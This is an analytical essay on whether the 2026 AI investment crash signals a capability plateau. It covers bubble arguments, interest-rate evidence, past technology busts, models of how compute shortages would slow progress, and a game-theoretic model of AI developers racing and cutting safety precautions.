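Zitron starts with 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and Nvidia's Jensen Huang's statement that each gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion. He puts the total at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, although those inputs give $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion. He estimates that lenders supply barely $250 billion a year of data-centre debt and would have to supply two to four times as much. He also counts $375 billion of computing commitments by Anthropic, and says the company can honour them only if it reaches its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029. He thinks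 the AI industry as a whole needs at least $3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030.

In its strongest form, this argument holds even if AI disappoints no one. The companies have made commitments that assume very fast growth, so they could be unable to pay even with growth that would be excellent in any other industry. OpenAI's two flat months in the autumn were the sort of thing Zitron was worried about. The argument's weak point is the 190 gigawatts, because companies announce many data centres that they never build and so don't need to finance.

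None of these figures measures capability. If they are all correct, lenders and shareholders will lose a great deal of money, but the models could be improving quickly or slowly in the meantime.

### Marcus on unreliability

On November 13, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that AI developers all use similar techniques and data, so none can keep a lead, prices fall and profits are hard to find. He had predicted this in 2023, and the prediction has held up well. He also wrote that the stock price falls of the previous six months, 29% for Nvidia and 54% for CoreWeave, looked like a bubble popping.

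This part of the argument reasonably draws a financial conclusion from financial evidence, but that evidence is little help in judging whether AI capability has plateaued. Price wars would break out if the leaders had stalled and everyone else had caught up, but also if many companies were improving quickly together.

Marcus argues that unreliability explains both the weak returns and the limits of the technology. LLMs make mistakes and don't follow instructions well, so customers get less out of them than they expected. He cites studies that found little return on investment, as well as companies that boasted about replacing people with AI and then hired people again. In an earlier post, he allowed that AI might one day be a trillion-dollar market, but only with a different kind of AI that people can trust.

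If this is right, commercial results are evidence about capability. Customers in effect test a model's reliability every day, on work that no benchmark designer chose. They would notice if a model did excellent work one day and invented a court case the next, which a benchmark that records only the model's best attempts would not show. Marcus's argument therefore includes a mechanism linking capability to commercial results, which most arguments from share prices lack.

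However, Marcus's own point about price wars weakens this argument. If competition is enough to explain why AI companies make so little money, their poor profits are much weaker evidence that the product is unreliable. Slow reorganisation inside customers' firms can likewise explain their poor returns. Researchers can also test reliability directly, and Claude Fable 5.2 was much more reliable than its predecessor on *Humanity's First Exam*. Such models still fail far too often for many uses, but an unreliable product can be improving quickly. Marcus accepts that reliability may be improving. His doubt that it will improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment is a forecast about profits.

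Marcus has also made claims directly about capability. He told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". An essay in Fortune (2025) argued that the pure scaling of data and compute might be hitting a wall. Time horizons and mathematical results are the right evidence for judging these claims, and both have improved greatly since. But the Fortune essay was only about pure scaling, and developers have made some of their progress in other ways, such as giving models more time to reason.

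Three weeks before his post on the unravelling, Marcus (2026) described in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* a wave of AI-related hacking that some people were calling "Black October". A hacker can run an unreliable tool a thousand times and needs only one success. An AI company's revenue includes none of the hacker's profit, only a few cheap subscriptions, so revenue can be a poor guide even to what people are already doing with AI.

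### Fast progress doesn't rule out a bubble

People also make the opposite mistake. A commentary published by 凤凰网, *AI产业进入2.0阶段，不要说泡沫更应该是调整* (2026), treats talk of a bubble as a question of whether a technology's value is genuine. Because it considers AI's value genuine, it calls the autumn's events an adjustment. Much of its analysis is careful. It separates share prices from spending plans, and it expects new investment to slow because of power shortages, better use of existing chips and more expensive financing. But its definition implies that no useful technology could ever have a bubble, and internet shares were in one in early 2000 even though the internet was useful.

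Dan Ives, the optimistic analyst, came close to the same error after the worst week of the crash. He wrote that the market was heavily discounting the idea that AI was about to start a fourth industrial revolution, and that selling was the wrong move (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). But the shares could be too expensive even if the revolution began on schedule, because competition might keep profits well below what investors had assumed.

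Earnings provide some better evidence against a bubble. Croucher reports that, according to the European Central Bank, hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept pace with expectations. But the bank warned that a debt-funded boom could end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy. It cited forecasts that the biggest US technology companies could spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

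Progress can even help to burst a bubble. Croucher mentions a possible shift to frontier models that need less computing power than people had expected. That would greatly help capability but badly hurt anyone who had borrowed to build a data centre. As Cahn puts it, "CapEx and AI are not the same thing." The possibility of such a shift is one reason to put the chance of a crash without a plateau at something like 25% rather than 5%.

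### What interest rates might reveal

Share prices are a confusing guide to what investors believe about AI, so some economists have looked at interest rates instead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and no reason to save if they expect AI to have killed everyone by then. Either belief reduces saving, so borrowers have to offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

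A textbook formula makes this precise. If *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* the expected growth of their consumption, *γ* how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, and *δ* the yearly chance of extinction, the real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + γg + δ

With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, *γ* equal to 1 and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define beneficial transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Growth that fast would push the rate above 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but the extinction risk were 5% a year, the rate would be 8%. Even a 10% chance of 30% growth would add nearly three percentage points to the original 3%.

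Share prices are a less clear signal. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, and either effect could be larger. Fear of extinction lowers share prices, so a crash could mean that investors had become more worried about powerful AI, though nothing suggests that this happened in 2026.

To test the link between growth and interest rates, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked government bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative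 AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) took the first view and treated market prices as a forecast that transformative AI was improbable by 2043.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings valuable new products, such as treatments that add healthy decades, people may want to save more to buy them.

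Later evidence made the theory harder to apply. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, although on the simple theory impressive models should raise long-term yields.

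Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi needed to know how often a fall like this would happen by chance. They picked as many random dates in each calendar year as there had been real releases, and did this 5,000 times. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bond, the falls were larger than chance would easily explain in the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, but not in the window of 30 days on each side.

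They also sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a site where people predict future events. In the weeks around 17 of the releases, the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and around the other 13 it moved later. The falls in yields were concentrated around those 17 releases. So bond investors seem to respond to news about AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts.

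Nobody has established why. In the simplest model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that yearly chance would have fallen by about three points in total, and it is hard to believe that investors ever thought an extreme outcome was that likely. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes large and discuss several other explanations.

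In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises economic growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. Rates may also fall because good news about AI makes the US government's finances look sounder. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that long-term yields rose after releases of open-weight models and fell after releases of closed ones.

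The autumn crash is therefore unlikely to be useful as a forecast. Under Chow and colleagues' theory, long-term real rates should have clearly fallen if investors had suddenly stopped believing in transformative AI. Croucher reports that ten-year yields were still close to 5% after the worst week. But that figure includes expected inflation, the central bank was raising rates, and the more recent studies leave it unclear which way yields should have moved. Bond traders also know little about unreleased models, so even knowing exactly what they believe wouldn't settle what those models can do.

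### Had the technology stalled in earlier busts?

Past investment busts provide a rough check on the illustrative numbers. If investors usually pull out after a technology has stalled, a crash is stronger evidence of a stall than the example assumed.

| Bust | What happened to the money | Had the technology stalled first? |
|---|---|---|
| First AI winter, 1970s | Governments in Britain and the US cut research funding | Largely yes |
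| Second AI winter, late 1980s | Government funding shrank and specialist companies failed | Partly |
| Dot-com and telecom crash, from 2000 | Telecom shares lost $4 trillion and capital investment halved | No |
| Self-driving retrenchment, 2022 | Funding fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023 | No, but it was years late |

The first AI winter is the sceptics' best example. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises. Programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. Funders who then cut their support were responding at least partly to a real technical barrier.

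The second winter was more complicated. Companies in the 1980s sold expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language that AI researchers preferred. Expert systems were limited because their rules were expensive to update and failed on cases nobody had foreseen. But Lisp machines lost out to general-purpose workstations, which progress in computing had made cheaper. While expert systems stalled, researchers were developing the methods for training neural networks that modern AI still uses.

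According to 虎嗅网, this was the only true winter in AI's history, because people left along with the money. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. That year Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy, and in 1995 a finance company bought its assets for about $535,000. Researchers leaving the field may be a better sign of a stall than falling share prices, since researchers know more than investors about whether their methods are working.

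The telecom industry crashed even though its technology worked. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, attribute the boom that began in 1997 to rapid changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. The forecasts were badly wrong, and the bust began in 2000. By then companies had borrowed more than $1 trillion, according to Noam (2006). Noam adds that telecom research "withered", but this happened after the funding was lost. Demand eventually caught up with the networks, though many of the companies that built them were gone by then.

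The self-driving case is the closest to AI today. In 2016, Ford said it would launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. In 2022, with no such car on sale, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company. Companies had kept six of the 95 dated promises about self-driving that 虎嗅网 collected. Yet in June 2022, General Motors started charging passengers for driverless taxi rides in San Francisco, three years late.

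Funding for self-driving companies later recovered, reaching $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, well above the 2021 total even after adjusting for inflation. But investors had become much choosier. Waymo alone received 68% of the funding between 2024 and 2026, whereas the leading company had received 23% between 2016 and 2021. An investor who had concluded in 2022 that the technology was finished because it had missed a deadline would have been wrong.

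AI as a whole had a smaller dip at the same time, with private investment falling by 22% in 2022, its largest annual fall since 2013. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so anyone judging AI only by investment would have become more doubtful just before it took off.

The four busts in the table give a direct but crude estimate of the share of crashes that follow a stall. One clearly followed a stall, and the expert-system bust partly did. Counting the expert-system bust as half gives 37.5%, the same as in the worked example. With so few cases the exact match is luck, and counting that bust as zero or one would give 25% or 50%. The table can't show how often crashes happen during a plateau, because it leaves out plateaus and periods of progress without a crash.

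## How a loss of money or users would slow capability

In the telecom crash, research declined after it lost funding, and the same could happen to AI. Even if a crash in AI investment is weak evidence that capability has already stalled, it could cause a stall later by leaving developers short of computing power.

### From share prices to new models

A fall in share prices has to pass through several steps before it affects what the best models can do. The delays in this table are rough judgements.

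| Step | Delay | What softens the blow |
|---|---|---|
| Finance gets dearer | Days to months | Profits from other businesses; money already raised |
| Companies cut capital spending | Months to over a year | Signed contracts; construction under way |
| Less new computing power comes online | One to two years | Installed chips; cheaper chips; sales of failed companies' assets |
| New models improve more slowly | Months | Developers can protect the next training run by cutting experiments |

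When a company's share price falls, it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. A company worth $500 billion can raise $10 billion by selling about 2% of itself, but after a 50% fall it has to sell about 4%. Credit can tighten even before share prices fall. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that worldwide AI debt issuance dropped from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, while share prices were still rising toward their October record. Monthly totals are erratic because a few very large bonds can make up much of a month's issuance, but a data-centre executive also told the Financial Times that finance had become much harder to get.

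Companies with large profits from other businesses can keep building when lenders refuse to fund them, though they have less cash to spare than they used to. Five technology giants were set to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which was reducing their cash flow (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

Spending responds slowly because companies order chips and sign construction contracts long in advance. On November 13, 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis revised a forecast of AI accelerator spending published eleven days earlier. The revision left 2026 almost unchanged and made the largest cuts three and four years out, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) and *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

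| Year | New forecast of spending on AI chips | Change from the previous forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $627 billion | −19% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | −40% |

SemiAnalysis attributed the cuts mainly to slower revenue growth at AI developers and tighter finance, but it still expects spending to rise every year. Some forecasters had predicted slower growth before the crash. Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* reports that UBS expected growth in hyperscalers' capital spending to fall to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. For comparison, TrendForce put nine cloud companies' 2026 spending at 106% above 2025's, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

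If spending merely stopped growing, computing power would grow much more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, companies would add 70 units to a stock of 30 in a year, bringing it to 100. If the same spending bought another 70 units in each of the next two years, the stock would rise to 170 and then 240. Annual growth would fall from 3.3-fold to 1.7-fold and then 1.4-fold, even though spending had not fallen. If each dollar also bought 40% more computing power every year, growth would fall more gradually, to 2.0-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold over the next three years, and eventually settle at 1.4-fold.

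Falling chip prices would partly offset a loss of funding. 456X Semi-AI notes that SemiAnalysis's cuts mostly reflect lower prices, and that the total area of silicon sold holds up far better than spending. A developer that still has money after a bust could therefore buy more computing power per dollar.

Construction is harder to restart. After the November elections, UBS estimated that pauses in building could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity the US was expected to add in 2028, Reuters reported. Capacity due in 2027 is presumably safer because more of it already has permits. SemiAnalysis allowed for delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

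The UBS figure covers only one year's additions to computing power, so the shortfall in the total stock would be proportionally smaller. If computing power were still growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the stock at the end of 2028 would be new. Losing 30% of the new part would leave the stock 21% smaller than planned, which is a little over two months' growth. If growth had already slowed to 1.4-fold a year, the loss would be under 9% of the stock, or about three months' growth. Pauses lasting several years would cause a much larger shortfall.

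Installed chips keep running whoever owns them. If a neocloud (a company that rents out AI chips) goes bankrupt, a buyer who gets its data centres for a third of what they cost can rent them out cheaply and still make a profit. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that in November 2026 such companies said they had customers lined up for years, so a buyer would probably have found tenants easily at that time.

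Frontier capability depends on how much computing power the leading developer has, which could rise while the industry's total stagnated. If one developer bought a failed rival's data centres and hired its researchers, it might train a larger model than either could have alone. The commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* who expected survivors to do this estimated that a company with revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion could pay for 2 to 4 gigawatts of training capacity, and as much again for serving customers. OpenAI's annualised revenue is already in that range, though the company has many other costs.

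Developers can also hide a compute shortage for a while. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its R&D compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. If such a developer lost 30% of its R&D compute, it could still train its next model at full size by cutting experiments by a third. The shortage would first show in the models after that one.

### A model linking time horizon to compute

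*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a shortage of R&D compute would slow progress. It starts from the observation that OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizon both grew exponentially between 2018 and 2025, at nearly the same rate.

Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the compute used for training and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms make a given amount of compute go twice as far, *A* doubles. The product *AC* is called effective compute, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that it determines the horizon:

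Y = F(AC)

They make no assumption about the shape of *F* except that it is smooth. They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments. If *E* is the compute spent on experiments,

dA/dt = k A^(1−β) E^λ

Here *k* is a constant, *λ* sets how much extra experiments help and *β* how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *kE*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If algorithms improve too quickly for the available experiments, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, the reverse happens. Growth therefore settles at the rate where the two keep pace:

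growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Now let *γ* be the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The horizon then grows at *γ* times the combined growth of *C* and *A*. If developers split their R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both parts grow as fast as the total, so

growth of Y = γ (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Since horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, *γ* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These are continuous growth rates, so growing fourfold a year is twice as fast as doubling every year, because growing fourfold takes two doublings.

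The formula fits the past reasonably well. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. With R&D compute growing fourfold a year, those values give a doubling time of 6.8 months for the horizon, close to METR's figure of seven months.

After a slowdown, the new doubling time equals the old one multiplied by the logarithm of the old yearly growth factor for compute and divided by the logarithm of the new factor. If compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, a seven-month doubling time becomes 7 × ln 4 / ln 1.4, or about 29 months.

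| Yearly growth of R&D compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth of the horizon in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 116-fold |
| 3-fold | 9 months | 43-fold |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 11-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 29 months | 3-fold |
| 1.2-fold | 53 months | 1.9-fold |
| None | Never doubles | None |

The last row shows a true capability plateau, so in this model a severe enough bust would cause one. The plateau would arrive gradually, because the formula describes the rate at which progress eventually settles. If compute stopped growing, researchers could still run experiments on the chips they had, but each year's improvements would be smaller than the last. With *β* set at 1 for illustration, the horizon would slightly more than double in the first four years without compute growth, then rise by about a third in the next four.

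Zero growth is an extreme case because companies would have to buy only enough chips to replace those that failed, and no leading developer could expand while others shrank. If spending stayed flat and chips improved each year, growth would be closer to the 1.4-fold row.

### The Llama and Qwen test, and the forecasts

If the model is right, *γ* should be the same at every scale and for every set of algorithms, so plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with equal slopes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained models of several sizes in much the same way, so compute varies within a family while the algorithms stay the same. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks,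 but less carefully than METR usually does.

The comparison used 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. After removing differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The lines flattened slightly at the top, perhaps because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of training data to model size varied within the family. Correcting for that raised the figure to 95%.

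A slope of 0.45 means that ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 if the algorithms don't change. The test supports the link from effective compute to horizon, though with data from only two families. It doesn't test the model's more doubtful claim, that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which imply a planned slowdown in compute growth from about 2028, without a crash. They forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend implied. At 80% reliability, they forecast a delay of seven years.

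A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. If the horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 29 months after that, a milestone four doublings away arrives about a year late, and one six doublings away arrives nearly five years late.

Progress has already been faster than these dates implied. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a time horizon of one working week, so a horizon of one working month is about two doublings away, or seven to eight months at the late-2026 pace. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which returns to compute diminish, because a curve fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than a line. That version delayed even a one-week horizon by seven years, so its forecast has been even less accurate.

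The formula has trouble explaining the late-2026 pace. It implies that R&D compute would have to grow about fifteenfold a year for the doubling time to fall from seven months to 3.6, while the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. A leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world's stock if it takes a larger share, but not that much faster for long. Outsiders have little data on developers' compute since 2024, so nobody can do this calculation properly. Still, something besides compute has probably sped up progress, at least on checkable tasks like METR's, and that other factor might continue through a bust.

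### Getting more research from the same chips

The basic model leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, using values estimated for OpenAI, halving compute growth cut the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same values, if compute stopped growing but the number of researchers kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the time horizon would still double about every five years. A bust would probably slow hiring too, which would bring the result closer to the basic model's.

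AI systems that do research are a more serious exception, because a developer can get more research done by improving them, without hiring anyone. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and say that their forecasts apply only until it does.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to continue without more staff or chips. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, and they estimate that this adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point on the index makes AI research 15% more productive, that gain raises research effort by about 1%, enough to produce the next 1% improvement. Progress would speed up without more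 staff or chips if the productivity gain per point were above 15%, and would fade without more of either if it were lower.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

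A bust would therefore slow software progress along with hardware if it came while the figure was below 15%. Once the figure had reached 15%, developers could keep accelerating software progress through a bust, using the chips they already had.

Even then, the acceleration might be brief, because AI may be good at improving some parts of the training process and poor at improving others. If half the computing power used in training goes to a part that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts. AIs doing research also need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so computing power could become the bottleneck again.

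### Does algorithmic progress need growing compute?

Suppose hardware stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at their old rate. The damage would be limited, and how limited depends on how fast that rate is. Estimates vary enormously:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.
- *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.
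- Whitfill and colleagues derive about 3.5-fold from their own model, with a confidence interval from roughly twofold to 37-fold.

If compute grows fourfold a year, it directly accounts for more than half of the growth in effective compute when algorithms improve threefold a year, but only a quarter when they improve sixtyfold.

However, algorithms may not keep improving at their old rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its main calculation assumed that this gain was the same for small and large models. The paper also considered whether new algorithms help more at larger scale, and concluded from its data that the effect was negligible.

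Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. The components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding improvements that other researchers had measured still left the total below a hundredfold at small scale.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and this gain grows with scale. An LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute developers used in 2023 and got a gain of about 350-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted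 for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If that pattern holds, a bust would slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Developers would stop getting extra benefit from methods that work better at larger scale. They would also find it harder to discover new ones, because a method that works very well on a huge model may look mediocre on a small one.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows, so a software-only explosion would be impossible.

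The experiments have large gaps. The biggest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are long extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in training data, and their study stops before developers began training models by trial and error to reason at length. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. These newer methods have driven much of the recent progress, and little is known about how far they depend on scale.

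A later paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), also attributes most frontier gains to compute, which grew close to 5,000-fold over the period it covers. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability, so some have valuable methods that others lack. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company may keep such methods secret. In a bust, staff leaving failed companies could take these methods to new employers, and weaker developers might catch up even while the frontier slowed.

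### How long would a bust delay AI?

Before the 2026 crash, informed guesses about the effect on when dangerous AI would arrive ranged from modest to a delay of perhaps a couple of years if AI shares halved. The LessWrong commenter guessed that compute in 2031 could be as little as a third of what it would otherwise have been.

These guesses are closer than they look, because the time needed to make up a threefold shortfall depends on how fast compute is growing. It takes about nine and a half months if compute grows fourfold a year, which many people would call a modest delay. It takes 19 months at twofold growth and more than three years at 1.4-fold. The commenter expected growth to slow towards the rate at which hardware improves once the leading companies each had about 10 gigawatts, even without a bust. A crash just before that point would therefore cause a longer delay than the same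 crash in 2024.

There is a good argument that a loss of money would slow AI more than it slowed the internet. The internet could keep improving after 2000 because companies had already laid the cables, and new websites didn't need several times as much cable every year. Frontier AI, however, has advanced by using several times as much compute every year. As the example of flat spending showed, growth in compute falls sharply as soon as spending stops rising, even if all the existing chips stay in use.

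The main counterargument is that a crash may not last long enough to slow capability much. Projects already under way will keep adding computing power for a year or two after a crash, and the models that developers train on it may be impressive enough to bring investors back. A dip in spending that reverses within a year might barely affect capability, but five years of flat spending would clearly slow it, unless AI could by then do most of the research itself.

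Of these guesses, a delay of a year or two seems most reasonable for a serious bust, in which spending stays flat for a few years but the richest companies survive. The main reason to doubt this estimate is that compute alone doesn't seem to explain the speed-up of 2026.

### What a loss of users would do

Losing users would affect capability less directly than losing investors. Users supply revenue, but Cunningham and colleagues note that developers fund most of their spending with outside investment. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about twice its revenue, so losing a tenth of that revenue would have cost it under 5% of what it spent, and it would have saved some of that by serving fewer customers. Losing free chatbot users could even leave more chips for research.

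Revenue matters more for its effect on investors' expectations. SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts partly because developers' revenue had grown more slowly for one quarter. A long adoption slowdown could therefore cause an investment bust and then slow capability through all the steps from finance to chips. Slow adoption would do less harm if investors expected it, since they would have planned for it.

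Users also supply data. When people use a model for real work, its developer can learn where it fails and, if the terms of use allow, train the next model on those cases. Cunningham and colleagues include this as a separate feedback loop, in which more capable AI leads to more economic activity, which produces more data and therefore better AI. Losing this data would probably matter least in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It would matter more for tasks like scheduling hospital appointments, which a developer can learn little about without a hospital as a customer.

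AI developers can use their own models without outside customers. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report from Anthropic that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since AI can write many that nobody needs. But both figures show heavy use of AI inside the companies that build it, at a time when only about a quarter of US firms used it.

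AI that is good at research can speed up AI development even if it is nearly useless to an insurance company. Slow adoption in other industries would therefore leave this feedback loop intact as long as developers could pay for the chips. A developer that lost most of its customers could continue only while investors still expected its research to make money later.

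## Racing and regulation under each slowdown

Developers skip precautions when they think speed will help them win. The effect of a slowdown on racing therefore depends on how many rivals are left, how close they are and what a company loses by coming second.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is set at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions lower a team's score. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

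The maximum skill level, *µ*, sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 10, skill can be worth up to ten points, while dropping every precaution gains a team only one. If *µ* is 0.5, the least skilled team can beat the most skilled one by taking no precautions while the other takes them all.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

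Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and there it has only made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

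s = µ / (en)

If *µ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. Call it Δ. The runner-up can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, by more than Δ, and this is not worth the extra risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore takes precautions up to that level and no further. Putting some illustrative values into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

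| Teams | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Having fewer teams, less enmity between them or a bigger role for skill makes the race safer. Knowledge of teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close.

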